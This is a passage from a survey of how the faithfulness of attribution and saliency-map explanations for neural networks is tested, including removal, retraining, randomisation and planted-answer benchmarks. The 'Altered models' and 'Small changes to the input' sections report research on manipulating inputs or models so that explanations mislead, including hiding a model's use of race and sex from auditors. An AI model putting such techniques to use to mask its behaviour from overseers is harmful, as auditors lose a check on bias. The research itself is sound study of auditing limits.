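Sufficiency does not distinguish the first two rankings, because "superb" alone is enough. Comprehensiveness does, but even the best ranking gets only 0.67, because removing one word never changes the model's score. The best ranking could reach 1 for a model that needed both words. Comprehensiveness therefore depends on how redundant the model's evidence is as well as on the quality of the explanation.

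It also depends on the model's confidence. If removing the same words lowers the logit by 2 in two models, the probability falls by 0.04 in a model that starts at a logit of 5 and by 0.46 in one that starts at 1. Comparisons between methods are therefore safer when all the methods explain the same model, and they need a random ranking as a reference point. *ERASER* meets both conditions. Its results for film reviews were:

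| method | agreement with words people marked | comprehensiveness | sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, while LIME did best on both removal measures. On a fact-checking task, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores, while LIME's was 0.212. This is further evidence that attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. However, LIME has an advantage on these measures because it fits its linear model to the network's outputs on texts with words removed, which is close to what the test measures.

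Removal also produces unnatural inputs, so some of the fall may come from their strangeness. Lyu and colleagues consider this worse for text than for images, since deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid blanks by averaging over every token that could stand in a position, weighted by how likely the model considers it given the rest of the prompt:

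score of a token = log(probability of the response with the actual token / average probability over possible tokens)

If a response has a probability of 0.6 with the actual token and 0.3 on average, the score is log 2, or 0.69. But in "New York City", nearly all the weight would fall on "York" itself, so "York" would score close to zero even if the response depended on it.

### Controlling how much text remains

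Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras proposed a softer removal test in 2023, and Zhao and Boxuan Shan applied it to models that generate text in 2024. The test measures sufficiency by keeping each word with a probability equal to the word's attribution and replacing the other words' embeddings with zeros. It measures comprehensiveness by removing each word with that probability. Unlike in *ERASER*, higher is better for both measures.

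Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that this favours dense attributions, which give many words a substantial score. When they explained Llama-3.1-8B's judgements of film reviews, random scores left an average of 80 words per review and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while integrated gradients left 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores are not more faithful, so the difference probably arose because the model was given more of each review.

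Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the new scores average a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The order of the scores stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The correction can't change a score of exactly 0, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0.

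They also introduce an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. For each generated token, it gives word i in one layer the score

max(0, λi × (g · vi))

where vi is the word's value vector and g is the gradient of the token's logit with respect to the attention layer's output. The weight λi resembles an attention weight, but Huang and Chan rescale the similarities between queries and keys to run from 0 to 1 instead of applying a softmax, so more words get a sizeable weight. The product g · vi is the gradient with respect to word i's attention weight, so the method is close to multiplying attention by its gradient, which did well in Fan and colleagues' clinical tests. It took 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients.

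Huang and Chan compared nine methods, including random scores, on five datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On both models, Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness but ranked seventh for sufficiency, ahead of only Zhao and Shan's ReAGent and random scores. No method clearly led on sufficiency, although gradient times input was in the top three for both models.

Grad-ELLM's lead in comprehensiveness is fragile. On one model it scored 0.520 and DeepLIFT scored 0.517. On the other, their averages were 0.919 and 0.887, but these depend heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The measure divides the change in the output by the change that an all-zero input would cause, so its values become large when the second change is small. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 on BoolQ and less than 0.8 on each of the other datasets. Without BoolQ, it would rank fourth on this model, behind DeepLIFT,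 attention and value zeroing, which sets a word's value vectors to zero and measures the effect.

Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures, which gives it a further advantage. In ordinary insertion tests, which add words in order of importance, Grad-ELLM did worse than every method except random scores and ReAGent. They attribute this to its dense scores, since small errors can change the order of words with similar values.

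Most methods did better than random scores only when π was above about 0.5. On one model, random scores averaged 0.499 for comprehensiveness, the same as integrated gradients and slightly higher than gradient times input. Huang and Chan cannot say whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context before any word becomes useful.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues deal with unnatural inputs by training a new network on them. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has three steps:

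1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution. They trained five networks for each setting to check that the results were stable.

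Removing pixels at random shows why retraining matters. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. After Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, not missing information.

They then tested attribution methods on ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food:

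| method | compared with a random ranking |
|---|---|
| gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | worse at every level of removal |
| SmoothGrad | worse |
| the three basic methods with squared values | slightly better |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | far better |

An edge filter, which doesn't use the network, matched or outperformed the three basic methods. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. For example, if a pixel's gradient is 4 in one noisy copy and −4 in another, SmoothGrad averages them to 0, while the average of the squares is 16. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why squaring or taking the variance helps so much, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

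A retrained network can often predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, so ROAR may partly favour maps that mark connected areas for removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides evidence for this. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, Grad-CAM and Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps nearly closed the gap, even though smoothing adds no information about the network. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

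The more basic objection is that retraining replaces the network under study. Suppose a network uses only x1, but x3 always equals x1 in the data. A correct attribution ranks x1 first. After we remove x1 and retrain, the new network can use x3 instead, so accuracy doesn't change and the correct attribution scores poorly on ROAR. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes the test as more informative about the important features of a dataset than about a particular model. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can themselves become cues. For example, if exactly the pixels that belong to a bird are removed, the retrained network can recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

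Hooker and colleagues anticipated the problem of redundancy. They argue that repeating the test at several levels of removal will reveal it, because accuracy drops sharply once the last copy of the redundant information is gone. They also argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This second argument is weaker, because a fall shows that the pixels help to predict the label, but different networks may predict it in different ways.

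ROAR was tested on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried information. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 useless features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. ROAR can therefore show that a fall in accuracy does not come merely from unfamiliar inputs, but a poor result does not prove that an attribution misdescribes the original network.

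### Randomising the network

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that keep the image fixed and change the network. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The other trains the network on randomly assigned labels, so it can only memorise the training images. If an explanation depends on what the network has learned, it should change in both cases.

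Guided backpropagation failed the first test. Its maps looked almost the same after the higher layers were given random weights, and so did maps combining it with Grad-CAM. Plain gradient and ordinary Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the object's outline, even though the network could no longer recognise the object, because both methods multiply by values taken from the input. The result for guided backpropagation agrees with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, and Sixt and colleagues later found the same problem in several relevance propagation rules.

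Lyu and colleagues consider this kind of test more reasonable than implementation invariance, which requires networks with the same outputs to have the same explanations. Two sorting programs can produce the same list by different steps, so their explanations should arguably differ. But passing a randomisation test is necessary, not sufficient, for faithfulness, because a method that draws fresh random noise for every network would also pass.

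Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld replied in 2021 that the results depend partly on the task. If every image has one object on an empty background, even an untrained network can respond only to the object, so a similar map after randomisation may be correct. In a handwritten digit with 600 black pixels out of 784, gradient times input gives the black pixels a value of zero whatever the weights are, so the maps before and after randomisation agree on those pixels. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some of the earlier conclusions may be due more to the choice of task than to a fault in the methods.

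The result also depends on whether researchers keep the signs when they compare the maps. Suppose a pixel map changes from (3, −2, 1) to (−3, 2, −1) after randomisation. The signed maps are exact opposites, but they become identical if we take absolute values, as is done for many saliency maps.

In 2023, Alexander Binder, who had helped to develop LRP, and colleagues raised two further objections to the randomisation test. First, it can favour noisy methods, because maps whose pixels vary independently of their neighbours do well even if they contain no useful information. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. A channel that was strongly active before will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. They also found that randomisation tests and removal tests rank methods differently.

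These replies are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, because the evidence against it includes maps that barely change between classes in a trained network.

### Planting the right answer

Experimenters can also avoid the circularity by creating data in which they know which features matter, as Tonekaboni and colleagues did in their simulated tests of RETAIN. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek published a visual version, CLEVR-XAI, in 2022. It consists of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, questions about them, and masks showing which objects are relevant to each question. One of its measures is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the mask. A map with a positive relevance of 6 inside the mask and 2 outside scores 0.75.

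Arras and colleagues found that the z-plus rule of relevance propagation highlighted the relevant objects particularly well. This seemed to contradict Sixt and colleagues, who had shown that maps produced by this rule hardly depend on a network's later layers. Arras and colleagues suggested that the problem might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3% in the original study. For 1,000 examples, they compared the map for the correct answer with a map for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and a map for the correct answer to a different question. Changing the question clearly moved the highlighted regions, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

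The network's structure explains how both sides could be right about what they observed. Its convolutional layers produce an 8 by 8 grid of vectors. The network then forms all 4,096 pairs of grid positions and attaches a vector representing the question to each pair. From this point on, positions that match the question can respond more strongly, well before the final layers choose an answer. The z-plus rule detects this match, so its map highlights the relevant object even though it barely reflects what the final layers do.

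The benchmark therefore shows that the maps can find the object a question is about, but not that they explain the answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained the final layers to answer "sphere" whenever the correct answer was "cube", the map would not reveal the change. A mask that depends only on the question cannot detect this failure, so Sixt and Landgraf combined the mask with a change of answer.

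Tests with planted answers also rest on the assumption that the network uses the object that determines the correct answer, when it may have learned a shortcut instead. High accuracy makes a shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially if the scenes contain unintended clues. Writing down the network's function, as for the small network with one ReLU, removes the doubt, but such functions are much simpler than the networks people need to explain.

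### Predicting the effect of an intervention

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* turns these ideas into a definition. The user first specifies a set of interventions, such as masking a word, and an acceptable error. An attribution is faithful for these interventions if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution's scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the acceptable error.
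- Validity: the model's training included the kind of altered input or internal state that the intervention creates.

The paper uses the definition to explain why common methods are unreliable for models trained in the ordinary way. It claims only that nothing guarantees these methods will succeed, not that they always fail.

| method | condition without a guarantee | reason |
|---|---|---|
| gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM | agreement | sensitivity to small changes may not predict the effect of removal |
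| occlusion, SHAP | validity | training rarely includes the replacement values |
| probes | agreement | the model may contain information that it doesn't use |
| features from sparse autoencoders | agreement | reproducing the activations does not show that the model computes with these features |
| a model's written reasoning | agreement | the text may not match the computation behind the answer |

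Whether a method agrees with the interventions depends strongly on which ones the user includes. In the small network at (1, 1), removing either feature changes the score by 0, but removing both lowers it by 1. If we predict the effect of removing both by adding their attributions, the errors are:

| attributions | error when removing one | error when removing both |
|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
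| integrated gradients (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| equal scores of 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Every pair of numbers has a largest error of at least 1/3. A user who wants to predict the effects of both kinds of removal with a smaller error cannot use any attribution that gives this network one number per feature.

The definition can also be too easy to satisfy. The paper was written by the developers of Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked words. They attribute its outputs using leave-one-out, masking one word and recording the change in the logit. If the test also masks only single words, the attributions will automatically agree with it, because they are the effects it measures. A harder test would mask several words at once, as also happens in training, and check whether the individual scores predict the combined effect.

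Requiring validity would also rule out much of the evidence from removal tests. Huang and Chan replace embeddings with zeros in models that were not trained on such inputs, and they acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text. ROAR satisfies the condition, but only for the retrained network. Walker and Ewetz come closer to satisfying it for the original model by deleting whole sentences from a prompt, which often leaves text the model could have seen in training.

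## What users can infer from a local explanation

People usually look at an attribution because they want to act on it. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor wants to know whether a different postcode would change the decision. Both need to predict how the model would respond to a changed input, but even a correctly computed attribution may not let them.

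### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if the score is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(r). Suppose that income is the only feature, the reference income is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. Four small ReLU networks could compute these scores:

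| score | at 0 | at 0.5 | at 1 | at 1.1 | attribution | effect of raising income to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| smaller of 2x and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| smaller of 4x and 3 − 2x | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| larger of −2x and 2x − 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

Income has an attribution of 1 in the first three networks, but earning more would help the applicant in the first, make no difference in the second and hurt her in the third. In the fourth, income has an attribution of 0, although changing it strongly affects the score.

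The theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose a user has to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's input, and applies some rule to the attribution, such as "positive means rising". Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its performance on the least favourable model of each kind, and prove that

chance of recognising a rising score + chance of recognising a falling score ≤ 1

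Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0, so both total 1. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total. The same holds for telling apart any other pair of behaviours, such as a score that responds to a feature and one that ignores it.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. The proof adjusts the model outside the range to give the feature any desired attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the input, just as the third network rises steeply before it starts to fall.

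The theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients does. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Errors can be frequent even in simple cases, although a guarantee that covers the worst-case model is demanding and ordinary training may rarely produce such models. For example, suppose the score is ax² − x, the input is x = 1, and the reference inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The attribution is then 0.25a − 1 and the gradient is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 31% of the time.

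Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the response and which features had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel and users of these maps look at whole regions.

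### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose attributions show how the score responds. It also does not cover features that are either present or absent, such as a word in a review. For small enough changes, the plain gradient is reliable.

The most general alternative is to change the input and run the model again. An applicant who wants to know the effect of a particular rise in income needs one extra run. Guarantees that cover many possible changes require far more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that form a watermark, in a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. Detecting with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in these pixels can move the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

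The attributions in the table are still correct. An attribution of 1 is the difference between the score and the score at the reference income. Using that difference to answer the applicant's question is a mistake.

An attribution supports fewer conclusions about the world than about the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies only on the fact that many equally accurate models can exist for the same data. If income and rent carry almost the same information, one network may rely on income and another on rent, so a faithful ranking can change when a bank retrains its model. The bank can still use the ranking to describe the network it has deployed, but not to conclude that income predicts repayment better than rent does.

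### When explanation methods disagree

A user who runs several explanation methods on the same prediction often gets different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the raw values from different methods could not be compared.

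Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement is very strict, because it counts only the shared features that are in the same position. If one method's top four features are income, debt, age and savings, in that order, and another's are postcode, income, debt and age, feature agreement is 0.75 but rank agreement is 0.

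They compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, news texts and photographs:

| data and model | result |
|---|---|
| criminal defendants (COMPAS), 7 features, neural network | 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| news texts, LSTM | rank agreement mostly below 0.1 for the top 11 words |
| news texts, LSTM | rank correlation with other methods 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME, 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP |
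| photographs divided into segments, ResNet-18 | rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP |
| photographs, single pixels, ResNet-18 | rank correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad |

The results on the tabular data suggest that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so their rankings can differ without either being wrong. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may also grow with model complexity, since it was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression.

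In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases, but Krishna and colleagues chose the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this figure does not estimate how often methods disagree in practice. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

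Krishna and colleagues asked only 14 people how they resolve disagreements between explanations in their everyday work. Twelve (86%) described arbitrary rules of thumb or had no way of resolving disagreements. Seven of the twelve relied on personal preferences and five did not know what to do. The other two people proposed measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but methods can also agree because they share a weakness. For example, when either of two words is enough for the full score, gradients and leave-one-out both assign the two words little or no importance. A more useful first step is to decide whether the question is about the output's sensitivity to small changes, the effect of removing part of the input, or each part's contribution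 to the score, since this rules out some of the methods.

### Small changes to the input

Even a single method can give very different saliency maps for inputs that look the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed each pixel of 512 photographs by at most 8 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. They chose the changes to alter the saliency map but not the predicted class. In one photograph of a truck, they moved the map's focus from the truck to a cloud above it.

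Random changes of the same size disrupted the explanations less than deliberate ones, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, although integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate deliberately. So instability matters even to users who don't expect an attack.

Small changes to an image can alter its saliency map substantially, partly because images have so many pixels. Suppose a network computes g(w · x), where x has 10,000 pixel values and every weight is 0.01. Increasing each pixel value by only 0.01 raises w · x by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the slope of g varies over that distance, the gradient can change substantially. In this simple model the prediction usually changes too, but in deeper networks some changes to the input alter the map and hardly affect the prediction.

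Ghorbani and colleagues emphasise that the gradient is correct for both versions of the photograph. It measures the network's sensitivity at each point, and that sensitivity differs between the two. A map becomes misleading when a user treats it as an explanation of all similar-looking images.

### Curvature and smoothing

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so that their explanation maps matched a chosen target. They could make the map for a photograph of a dog match the map for a photograph of a cat, with almost no visible change to the dog photograph and little change in the probability of each class. This worked for six explanation methods, including integrated gradients and relevance propagation, with 100 images for each.

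Two nearby inputs with the same score can get different saliency maps if the surface formed by inputs with that score is sharply curved. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so it points the same way everywhere on a flat surface but can turn within a short distance on a sharply curved one. For example, the inputs on which x1² + x2² equals 0.0001 form a circle of radius 0.01. The points (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) on this circle are only about 0.014 apart, but the gradient points along the x1 axis at the first and the x2 axis at the second, so a saliency map would highlight different features.

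Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit for gradients scaled to length 1:

change in gradient direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface

The curvature of this circle is 1/0.01 = 100, and the distance along it between the two points is 0.0157, so the change is at most 100 × 0.0157 = 1.57. The actual change is 1.41. A ReLU network has kinks where the curvature is infinite, so this limit does not restrict the change there.

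As a defence, they smooth the kinks when computing the explanation but leave the network that makes the predictions unchanged. They replace each ReLU with the smooth approximation that Janizek and colleagues used for Integrated Hessians, in which a smaller β gives a gentler bend. The limit shrinks in proportion to β, and a β of about 1 worked well. Smoothing largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and maps computed this way were much harder to manipulate directly. For a network with one layer, the method is equivalent to SmoothGrad with suitable noise and infinitely many copies. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each per copy.

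The disadvantage is that the map now describes a smoother network than the one in use. In the small network at (1, 1), smoothing with β = 1 changes each feature's gradient from 0 to 0.27. A user who wants a rough idea of how the score behaves near that input may prefer 0.27, but it does not give the correct effect of a tiny change there.

### Altered models

A developer can also manipulate the explanations for every input at once by altering the model. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training three image classifiers with an added objective that favoured misleading maps. Some of the altered networks produced maps that highlighted the edge of the picture whatever it showed. Others swapped the maps for "elephant" and "fire engine" in pictures containing both.

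Training networks to produce misleading explanation maps lowered their ImageNet accuracy by about 2% for the first choice and 1% for the top five. The altered maps also appeared on validation images not used in the training. Training a network to alter one method's maps often altered other methods' maps too, so comparing several methods would not necessarily reveal the manipulation. Grad-CAM was among the methods affected, although it had passed the tests that randomise a network's weights.

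In another experiment, relevance propagation assigned high importance to race and sex in a model that predicted people's income. After the alteration, the explanation no longer showed this, though the model's accuracy was essentially unchanged. As with the networks whose use of gender was hidden from attention heatmaps, an explanation that shows no bias is poor evidence that the model is fair if the developer has a reason to hide bias. An auditor who can run the model could change the recorded sex in many applications and compare the predictions. This would detect direct use of sex, but not the use of other features correlated with it.

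### A source tag in horse photographs

The best-known success of saliency maps is the discovery of a shortcut in an image classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. Both recognised horses well. Relevance propagation highlighted the horse and its rider for a neural network, but for an older classifier based on Fisher vectors it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag.

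About one fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the collection came from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures often had such tags. Test accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same tags.

The map led Lapuschkin and colleagues to suspect that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and they confirmed this by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the classifier's prediction but barely affected the neural network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

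The neural network also relied on a shortcut. It needed square inputs, so the software padded the photographs at their edges, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from padding that continued a plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not notice this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only with an automated method that groups similar maps to reveal the different ways the network recognises the same class. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

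The same approach exposed the strategy of a network that played a pinball video game. The maps did not highlight the flippers, and a closer look at the games showed that the network scored by repeatedly nudging the table. In each of these cases, the evidence had a definite position on the screen or in the photograph, so a saliency map could display it.

### Cues that nobody expects

A user who already suspects that the model relies on the tag knows where to look on the map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case in which the user doesn't know the cue. They added artificial cues to training images to produce models that verifiably relied on those cues, then measured how well explanations exposed this reliance. Besides attributions, they tested explanations based on concepts and on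 influential training images.

The explanations were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially if it was not a visible object. For instance, a blurred background is a property of many pixels together, so a map that highlights the background does not show whether the network responds to the blur, the colours or the scenery.

Attributions also sometimes indicated that a model depended on a cue it did not use. These false alarms matter most when shortcuts are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models rely on a tag, and maps highlight it in 90% of those models but also in 30% of the other 900. The maps would flag 90 models correctly and 270 wrongly, so only a quarter of the warnings would be justified.

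*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut and concludes that they often contain a good deal of information about the shortcut, though people may not be able to see it. In the padding example, likewise, a grouping algorithm succeeded after visual inspection had failed. Both papers give reason to doubt that looking through heatmaps is an adequate check. An algorithm that compares many heatmaps may do better, provided someone then tests its suggestions by editing the inputs.

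### Chest X-rays and clinicians

Saliency maps of medical images can be compared with the judgments of experts who know where the disease is. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities best, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from maps computed on a coarse grid.

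These results are a good reason not to use a heatmap to outline a tumour or choose a biopsy site. They are less informative about faithfulness, because the network may have based its diagnosis on something other than the disease, such as a chest tube that shows the patient is already being treated. In that case, a map that misses the disease would be correct.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps improve doctors' decisions. In their study, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

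| AI assistance | change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 |

The biased models were deliberately built to use shortcuts, such as predicting pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Their heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians, but did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased predictions. An explanation that exposes a fault helps only if the user recognises the fault and disregards the prediction.

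Drew Prinster and colleagues reported in 2024 that the 220 physicians in their study trusted advice more quickly when it pointed to a region of the X-ray than when it was supported by comparison with typical examples, whether or not the advice was correct. People may treat a highlighted region as a sign that the system is competent, but a system can highlight a region just as easily when its diagnosis is wrong.

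Krishna and colleagues cite work outside medicine in which data scientists misunderstood popular explanation tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. They also cite a study of whether misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to deploy racially biased models. A developer who knows the method's limits and can rerun the model is much better placed to interpret an explanation than a clinician who sees one heatmap during a consultation.

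### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her main argument is that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to a complex model without being as complex as the model itself. A simpler explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

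Cynthia Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output but not how the network used them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight much the same parts of a photograph of a dog. A user who saw only the flute map could mistake it for a sensible explanation of the husky label.

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts another arrest within two years for defendants who are men aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary system then in use. A defendant can check them without any explanation method.

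The model accuracies in Krishna and colleagues' disagreement study support her point. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression and the neural network both had an accuracy of 84%. On a set of German credit applications, logistic regression reached 74% and the network 70%, although with 200 test cases this difference may be due to chance. A user could have avoided the disagreement between explanation methods by choosing logistic regression and reading its coefficients, without losing accuracy.

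Deep networks are much more accurate than simple models on photographs and language, so the usual objection is that this does not carry over to them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* offers some evidence against a large trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, even in language. The paper describes Steerling-8B, a model trained to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts drawn from a library of more than 33,000. It reports that this layer reduced performance by a small, fixed amount across a thousandfold range of computing power. The model scored within about 10% of the average of comparable models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

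Only the last step of Steerling-8B is interpretable. Its concept layer sits between an ordinary transformer and the final calculation of the logits, so each logit is exactly the sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder. For example, a logit of 2 might consist of 1.2 from "medicine", 0.5 from "formal writing" and 0.3 from unnamed parts of the representation. This breakdown does not show how the transformer decided that the prompt was about medicine. RETAIN's contribution formula has a similar limitation. The evidence on Steerling-8B's capability comes from its own developers.

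Another reply is that a simple model does not automatically lead to better decisions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see a simple model's workings predicted its output better than those who saw only its answers, but they were less likely to notice when it made a serious mistake. The extra information on the screen may have distracted them from the apartment's unusual features. This result does not refute Rudin's case for interpretable models, because people also need to be able to contest a decision or find an error in the data. But developers have to test such models with users too.

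Her claim that explanations of black boxes are necessarily wrong is too strong if it includes every local explanation. An explanation can omit most of a network's computation and still contain a true statement about the network. "Removing this tag weakens the prediction of a horse" is true of the Fisher vector classifier and easy to check, even though it does not describe how the classifier works. Her objection is much stronger against using a heatmap to justify a loan refusal or a prison sentence, because the person affected needs the actual grounds for the decision and a simple model could often provide them.
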